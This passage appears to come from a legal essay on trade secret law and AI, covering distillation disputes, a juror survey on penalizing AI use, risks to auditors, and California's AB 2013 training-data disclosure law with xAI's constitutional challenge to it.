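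Whether access was obtained honestly has since become a bigger part of the dispute. Sarah Tishler, a trade secret litigator, describes the later accusations in *Understanding AI Distillation in the Trade Secret Context*, an article on the website of her firm, Beck Reed Riden. In February 2026, OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions. Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. If a court accepted the accusations, the fake accounts could be improper means under almost any reading of the statute, including Hrdy's.

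American developers have also used the technique. Elon Musk testified in *Musk v. Altman* that his company xAI had "partly" distilled OpenAI's models, and said it was standard practice to use other AIs to validate one's own. That testimony could help a defendant, because courts may consider an industry's standards of commercial morality when deciding what is improper. It also suggests that distillation could be hard to prove, because a company may send very similar questions whether it is checking its model against a competitor's answers or training on them.

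Besides proving improper means, the plaintiff has to identify the secret that the defendant took. The teacher model's weights may be a trade secret, but the distiller never sees them. It sees only the outputs, which the company sells to its customers. Tishler describes a theory that avoids this problem by treating the model's overall learned abilities as the secret, since the owner lets customers use them only through a controlled service. The opposing view is that a customer who pays for access and studies the answers is doing ordinary reverse engineering. *Compulife* supports the first theory because it shows that a large collection can be secret even if each item is public. But Compulife already had a database for the defendants to copy, whereas a distiller's questions cause the model to produce new text.

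Tishler found no published decision directly on distillation and told the New York Times in June 2026 that its legality was unclear, according to *The New York Times Features Sarah Tishler’s Analysis of Legal Gray Areas*, from her law firm, Beck Reed Riden. *Prompt Injection Hacking*, a July 2026 alert from the law firm Kilpatrick, similarly concludes that no court has definitively decided whether prompt injection is improper means or reverse engineering, though the firm thinks existing authority favors companies that sue.

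### Whether jurors penalize the use of AI

*Compulife* also raises the question of whether people judge an act more harshly when a machine does it. Joseph Avery, Hrdy and Mike Schuster studied this in *The AI Penalty in Trade Secret Law*, forthcoming in the Stanford Journal of Law, Economics & Business. The Rutgers Institute for Information Policy and Law summarizes the experiment.

The researchers gave survey respondents, who stood in for jurors, one of two versions of a hypothetical case. In one, a competitor used AI to extract trade secrets from a company's website. In the other, a team of workers did so manually. Respondents then decided whether the competitor was liable.

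Of those who read the AI version, 73.3% found the competitor liable, compared with 60.3% of those who read the human version. The difference was statistically significant. The results also suggest that jurors might award higher damages when a defendant used AI.

The authors attribute the gap partly to the test for improper means, under which jurors may consider commercial morality and whether the owner could have foreseen and prevented what happened. People may expect a company to guard against workers copying its website but not against a new AI tool. The authors think patent law leaves less room for this bias because it depends less on whether the defendant did something bad.

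A majority of respondents found liability even when people did the copying. They seem to have been stricter than the *Compulife* court, which thought manual collection would hardly ever be improper, although the facts differed. Telling respondents that the information was a trade secret may have encouraged them to side with its owner.

Unlike survey respondents, real jurors hear evidence and arguments from both sides and must agree on a verdict, which could shrink or widen the gap. Hrdy told Law360 that the results don't mean "that AI use will always be seen as improper". She added that courts and juries may disapprove of AI because it is new, so the penalty could fade as people get used to it.

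### Auditors and researchers

Hrdy's analysis of these disputes is about competitors, so it applies to auditors and academic researchers only by inference. Much of their work looks fairly safe from a trade secret claim. An auditor might open an account without misrepresenting who they are, then measure how often a medical chatbot gives dangerous advice or whether its answers change with the patient's race. The company gives these answers to its customers, so it would be hard to argue that the wrong ones are secret.

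Trying to extract the system prompt is riskier, because that is the information OpenEvidence tried to protect. The DTSA has no general exception for research, and acquiring a secret by improper means can be misappropriation even if the person never competes with the owner. A researcher would usually have no profits to hand over, but publishing a prompt could cause the company a greater loss than a competitor's private use, because publication can end the secrecy permanently.

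How an auditor gets access also matters. Researchers sometimes pose as ordinary customers to see how a company treats them, but claiming a false professional identity would resemble the impersonation alleged against Pathway. To test a chatbot version reserved for doctors, an auditor would be safer working with a licensed doctor who uses their own account, although the terms may restrict that too.

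Large audits usually require automation, so *Compulife* is relevant to them. An auditor who publishes error rates has a good argument that the case doesn't apply, since error rates can't replace the product. The argument is weaker for an auditor who releases millions of the model's answers, because another developer could use them for distillation. The survey results are also some reason for caution about automated audits, but the survey's hypothetical defendant was a competitor, and jurors might be more sympathetic to a researcher testing whether a product is safe.

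An auditor who has taken no trade secret can still be sued for breach of contract. OpenEvidence's terms prohibited users from accessing its content with scripts and scrapers for any purpose. After the January 2026 ruling, its suit against Doximity continued for about nine months without a trade secret claim, and few academic researchers could afford to defend a case for that long.

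## California's training-data law and disclosure to governments

A government that wants to know what went into an AI model can order the developer to hand over or publish the information, rather than question the model through a chat window as a competitor or an auditor would. Hrdy has written much less about such orders than about reverse engineering, and most of what she has written appears in interviews with other scholars.

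### Hrdy on secrecy and public oversight

Hrdy states the problem most directly in an encyclopedia entry, *Trade Secrets and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which lists six issues that AI raises for trade secret law. The last is whether trade secrecy "stands in the way of transparency goals". The entry summarizes what commentators have said about these issues, so including the question doesn't show how Hrdy herself would answer it.

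In her article on ChatGPT, Hrdy expects the combination of trade secrecy and contract to affect governments as well as private parties when they try to learn how AI works, according to the Rutgers Institute for Information Policy and Law. But the solution she proposes there, keeping reverse engineering lawful, mostly helps people who have no power to demand documents.

In January 2024, Hrdy interviewed Charlotte Tschider, a law professor at Loyola University Chicago, for *Beyond the AI Black Box*. Hrdy asked about Tschider's suggestion that patents could serve the public better than secrecy because they require disclosure. Tschider thought this was true of a system's architecture and development process, and that publishing these could help with safety and fairness. She expected companies to do better by keeping training data and algorithms secret. She also warned that confidentiality agreements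 and data-sharing contracts would keep information hidden even without trade secret law.

Those are Tschider's views. Hrdy herself pointed out that a developer's whole collection of training data could be a "combination" trade secret. A developer could admit that each of its sources is well known and still claim the combination as a secret, as with Compulife's database of insurance quotes.

### What federal agencies may reveal

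Hrdy discussed government disclosure further in an interview with Christopher Morten (Written Description, *Christopher Morten*, 2022). The usual belief is that a federal agency can't release the trade secrets it collects from companies. Morten gave the example of Boeing's 737 Max. After two crashes killed hundreds of people, passenger groups and journalists asked the Federal Aviation Administration for details of the aircraft's software, and the agency said it could not legally disclose Boeing's trade secrets.

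The belief rests largely on the Trade Secrets Act of 1948, which makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose such information. But the Act applies only to disclosure "not authorized by law". Morten reasons that if Congress has given an agency the power to publish information, and the agency has adopted a rule for doing so, its staff commit no crime. The National Institutes of Health took this position when drug companies objected to its plan to publish details of their clinical trials. The agency doubted that the details were trade secrets, and said that a 2007 statute allowed it to publish them even if they were.

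If an agency's own regulations forbid disclosure, it would have to change them first, or the company could get a court order blocking the release. The Freedom of Information Act lets the public request federal records. It permits agencies to withhold trade secrets but, as Morten reads it, does not require them to, so it is less of an obstacle to disclosure than it seems.

Hrdy said she had been "primed to dismiss" the argument because of the 1948 act, but Morten convinced her that the government could disclose more than it does. She said the agency must have authority from Congress, write its regulations accordingly, and tell companies its policy openly without promising them secrecy. She was more comfortable with the idea because many secrets lose their value over time, and joked that some belong "in a museum" rather than a vault. Morten wanted most agencies to use the power in only a handful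 of cases.

A few days after publishing the interview, Hrdy added that, under section 1833 of the DTSA, the act does not prohibit "any otherwise lawful activity" by a federal, state or local government body. The provision would apply to California, which helps explain why a developer fighting a state disclosure law would rely on the Constitution rather than the DTSA.

### Confidential disclosure and publication

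A company doesn't lose a trade secret by sharing it with someone who has to keep it confidential. Employees, suppliers and regulators often learn secrets on these terms. The details of Boeing's software can remain secret after aviation regulators have studied them, because Boeing's competitors still don't know them.

Publication ends trade secret protection for whatever it reveals, because competitors may then read and use the information. A California appeals court ruled that this happens even if the owner never agreed to the publication, according to a summary by the law firm Seyfarth Shaw on JD Supra.

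California uses both methods in SB 53, a 2025 law on the most powerful AI models. Large developers must publish their safety frameworks, but they may remove trade secrets first. They must also send the state's emergency services office summaries of how they assess catastrophic risks from their internal use of the models. The public can't obtain those summaries through a records request.

Confidential disclosure is easier on the company, but the public has to trust the regulator to notice problems and act on them. In *Publicizing Corporate Secrets*, Morten (2023) proposes a compromise in which an agency shares secrets with selected outsiders for selected purposes, an arrangement he describes as a carefully bounded "garden". For instance, an agency could give access to journalists and academic researchers but not to the company's competitors. With an AI model, the agency might let a university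 team inspect the training data and publish its findings about bias, provided the team keeps the data confidential.

### What AB 2013 requires

California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI systems to post documentation about their training data on their own websites, including a "high-level summary" of the datasets they used. According to Chambers, the summary must address twelve topics. The governor signed the law in September 2024, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers systems released since the start of 2022 that are available to Californians, whether or not users pay.

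Several of the topics need only a short answer, such as whether the datasets contain personal information or copyrighted material and whether the developer bought or licensed them. Others require some description. The developer must identify the sources or owners of the datasets and explain how the data serves the system's purpose. It must give the number of data points, though a general range is enough, and state whether it cleaned or modified the data and, if so, why. It must also give the period in which it collected the data and the date it first used each dataset.

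The law exempts systems used for security and integrity, operating aircraft, or national defense. The Institute for Law & AI points out that the law has no exception for trade secrets, so a developer can't leave out an answer just because a competitor would find it useful.

The summaries are still far less than a copy of the data. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group that supports the law, stresses in CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) that it doesn't require companies to publish weights or source code. An illustrator who wants to know whether Grok, xAI's chatbot, learned from a particular drawing may find a source and a date range to look into, but no searchable list of works, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

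CAIDP also argues that removing certain material from the training data is probably the best way to keep a model from helping people make biological or chemical weapons, and that outsiders can't tell whether a developer has removed it without information about the data. AB 2013 would help only a little, because a developer that filters its data has to mention the filtering and its purpose but doesn't have to show that the filter worked.

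OpenAI and Anthropic have both posted disclosures. Elon Musk's company xAI, now called SpaceXAI, sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on December 29, 2025.

### xAI's claim that the law takes its property

Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes the complaint, in which xAI calls AB 2013 a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". xAI says its datasets and the ways it uses them are valuable because competitors don't know about them. It argues that forcing it to reveal this information is a taking that requires compensation under the Fifth Amendment.

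The leading case is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency research data to register its pesticides, and objected when Congress allowed the agency to disclose the data. The Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property under the Takings Clause. It considered the character of the government's action and its economic impact, but decided whether there had been a taking based on a third factor, whether the action interfered with the owner's "reasonable investment-backed expectations".

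The Court's decision depended on when Monsanto had submitted the data. From 1972 to 1978, the statute let companies mark submissions as trade secrets and guaranteed that the agency would not disclose them, so disclosing them would be a taking. After 1978, companies had notice under the statute that the agency might disclose health and safety data, so Monsanto could not reasonably expect secrecy for anything it submitted from then on. It also had no claim for most data from before 1972, when the law guaranteed neither secrecy nor disclosure.

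Morten concludes that there is no taking without an assurance of secrecy. Hrdy thought this was consistent with ordinary trade secret law, where protection depends on confidential relationships. She also thought most people would agree that taking a trade secret is not the same as taking land.

Under this reading, xAI's claim is weakest for datasets it assembled after September 2024, because the law had by then specified what developers would have to publish. The claim is stronger for older datasets, which is why the Institute for Law & AI says the law's retroactive reach could help xAI. California can answer that it never promised secrecy, and that the lack of such a promise was enough to defeat Monsanto's claim to its oldest data.

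But Monsanto had chosen to give its data to the government in exchange for permission to sell pesticides. xAI kept its data secret, and all it gets for publishing is the ability to keep serving Californians. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), a case about raisin growers, the Supreme Court said that selling produce is not a special benefit that the government can make conditional on giving up property. xAI could argue the same about selling a chatbot. This seems to be its best answer to *Monsanto*, although the raisin growers had to surrender part of their crop, while AB 2013 requires a description of the data.

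A more recent decision, *PhRMA v. Stolfi*, binds the judges who heard xAI's appeal. Drug manufacturers challenged an Oregon law that requires them to report the reasons for large price increases. The state posts the reports online but leaves out trade secrets unless it decides that the public interest requires disclosure. A district judge found that this exception took the companies' property. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, reversed that ruling in August 2025. It weighed factors like those in *Monsanto* instead of treating every disclosure of a trade secret as a taking.

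*Stolfi* helps California, but the two laws differ. Oregon decides case by case whether to publish a secret, and the manufacturers challenged the exception as a whole before any particular disclosure. AB 2013 gives the state no such choice, so a developer with a real secret can point to a definite loss. Drug companies have also been heavily regulated for decades, whereas AI developers had few disclosure duties before 2024 and can more plausibly say they didn't expect any. PhRMA, the manufacturers' trade association, asked the Supreme Court to review *Stolfi*, and xAI supported the request in March with its *Brief for Amicus Curiae X.AI LLC in Support of Petitioner* (2026).

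Even a successful takings claim might not stop the law. Morten told Hrdy that a court can't block a taking for public use and can only order compensation. The Supreme Court said much the same in *Knick v. Township of Scott* (2019), provided the owner has a way to get compensation. xAI wants an injunction, so it would have to explain why compensation wouldn't be enough. According to Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*, it has told the court that disclosure would give its rivals an unfair advantage.

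### The refusal of an injunction

On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continued. He found that xAI had standing to sue but hadn't shown it was likely to win on any of its constitutional claims.

The judge thought xAI's takings claim was unlikely to succeed as pleaded, because the company had described its secrets in the abstract. The ruling therefore leaves room for a better-supported claim. xAI would presumably have to identify something specific, such as a dataset that its competitors don't know about, and explain how a high-level summary would reveal it. It could ask to file those details under seal so that the lawsuit didn't disclose them.

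Many ordinary trade secret plaintiffs also lose because they describe their secrets too vaguely, but vagueness matters more under AB 2013 because a developer has some freedom in how it writes the summary. If a truthful but general answer satisfies the law, the developer may be able to comply without revealing any secret.

### How Hrdy's tests might apply

Hrdy's resume lists no article or post about AB 2013, and it is unclear whether she joined the brief that a New York University law clinic planned to file for intellectual property scholars. Any application of her work to AB 2013 is therefore an inference.

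In *Common Questions on AI and Trade Secrecy*, Hrdy counts training data among the things a developer may do best to keep secret, which partly supports xAI's position. But AB 2013 requires only a summary of the data. An answer in that summary would be a trade secret only if it were itself secret and its secrecy were worth something to a competitor. Hrdy defends the second requirement in *The Value in Secrecy*. Whether an answer qualifies would probably vary by topic.

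| What the developer must post | Likely strength of a secrecy claim | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the data includes copyrighted work or personal information | Weak | Competitors already assume that large models learn from both |
| Number of data points, in general ranges | Weak | A rough range gives a competitor little to act on |
| Sources or owners of the datasets | Depends on the source | The open web is an obvious source, but a small specialist supplier may not be |
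| Whether the developer cleaned the data, and why | Usually weak | Cleaning is standard practice, and the developer needn't explain its method |
| Dates of collection and first use | Weak for older models | The information loses value as newer models replace them |

xAI's strongest argument concerns the list of sources. Hrdy's point about combination secrets suggests that a complete list might reveal a valuable mixture even if competitors could guess most of the entries. But the amounts and proportions matter a great deal in training, and a high-level summary need not give them for each source.

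Her conditions for disclosure by federal agencies also favor California, since AB 2013 states its requirements openly and doesn't promise secrecy. But she was discussing information that agencies already hold, and she didn't say whether a state may order a company to publish information it has never given to any government.

### The appeal

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit (No. 26-1591). Popular AI reports that the company asked the court on November 18, 2026, to reverse Judge Bernal's decision, and that the court had not published a ruling by November 28.

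Much of the appeal concerns free speech. xAI says that California is forcing it to speak, and that the law's exemptions for security and defense systems discriminate by viewpoint. California replies that a summary of training data is "classic commercial speech" because it helps customers choose between products, according to its brief, quoted in MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). States have more freedom to require factual statements about a product than to regulate other speech. The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University supports California on this point. In *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), it argues for a relaxed standard of review and says that the law doesn't appear to burden xAI's speech unduly.

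The speech claim could have wider effects than the takings claim. A company doesn't need a trade secret to object to compelled speech, so a victory for xAI could threaten disclosure laws that already protect trade secrets. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts fear this outcome. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026) filed a brief supporting California together with 28 scholars and civil society groups.

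If California wins, takings claims will probably return as governments ask for more detail. An article in Lawfare predicts that some disclosure rules will eventually be specific enough to threaten trade secrets, even if AB 2013 is not. A law that made developers publish the exact proportions of their training data, for example, would be much harder to defend as requiring only a high-level summary.

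### Exceptions for the public interest

Many disclosure laws, including SB 53, try to avoid this conflict by letting companies withhold trade secrets. A company could label too much information a trade secret without the public being able to tell.

One response is to limit trade secret protection. Kilic (2024), in *Into Uncharted Waters*, favors public-interest exceptions. Another article in Lawfare applies a similar idea to AI safety bills, arguing that a company should not be able to withhold a trade secret when the public interest in disclosure is high enough. It adds that a law that always protects trade secrets may encourage companies to expect secrecy, which supports a later takings claim. That follows from *Monsanto*, where the government's promise of secrecy created the strongest part of the company's case.

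Oregon's drug-pricing law already works this way, and *Stolfi* shows that such an exception can survive a general challenge in the Ninth Circuit. But a manufacturer whose secret Oregon actually published could still argue that the state owed it compensation.

Keller and Aplin, in *Reconciling Trade Secrets and AI Public Transparency*, oppose exempting areas of significant public interest from trade secret law. They accept that the public has a right to understand AI systems, but expect such exemptions to be uncertain, overbroad, and ineffective. For example, a medical chatbot's error rates clearly matter to the public, and its system prompt might, but the developer couldn't know in advance what an official or judge would count as significant public interest. An exemption broad enough to remove that doubt could expose commercial details that patients don't need.

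Morten's controlled sharing would avoid part of this problem, because mistakenly sharing a secret with a few researchers does less damage than mistakenly publishing it. Controlled sharing would need an agency with the staff to collect the information, choose the researchers and enforce their duties. AB 2013 gives no agency that job and relies on whoever reads the developers' websites.
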